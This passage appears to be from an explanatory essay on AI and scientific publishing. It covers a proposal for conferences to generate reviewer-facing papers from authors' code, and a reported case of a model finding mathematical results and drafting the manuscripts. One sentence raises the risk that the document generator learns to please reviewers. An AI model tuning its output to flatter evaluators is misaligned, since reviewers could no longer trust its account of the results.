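*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that authors give up control of only the version of the paper that reviewers read. The conference would run the authors' code and generate this document from the results. Authors could improve the code or its documentation, revise their list of claims, or submit a structured rebuttal, but they couldn't edit the document. To make a weak result look stronger, they would have to change something the document is generated from. They could still do some persuading through the documentation, the rebuttal and the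 choice of experiments. The conference would also have to pay for the computing and make sure that its document generator didn't learn to please reviewers.

People and models often share the writing. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said that the model had found the arguments and that people had then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens at the price of an existing model. At that price, paying people to write up and check the results may become the main expense, which would give developers a strong reason to let the model do that work too.
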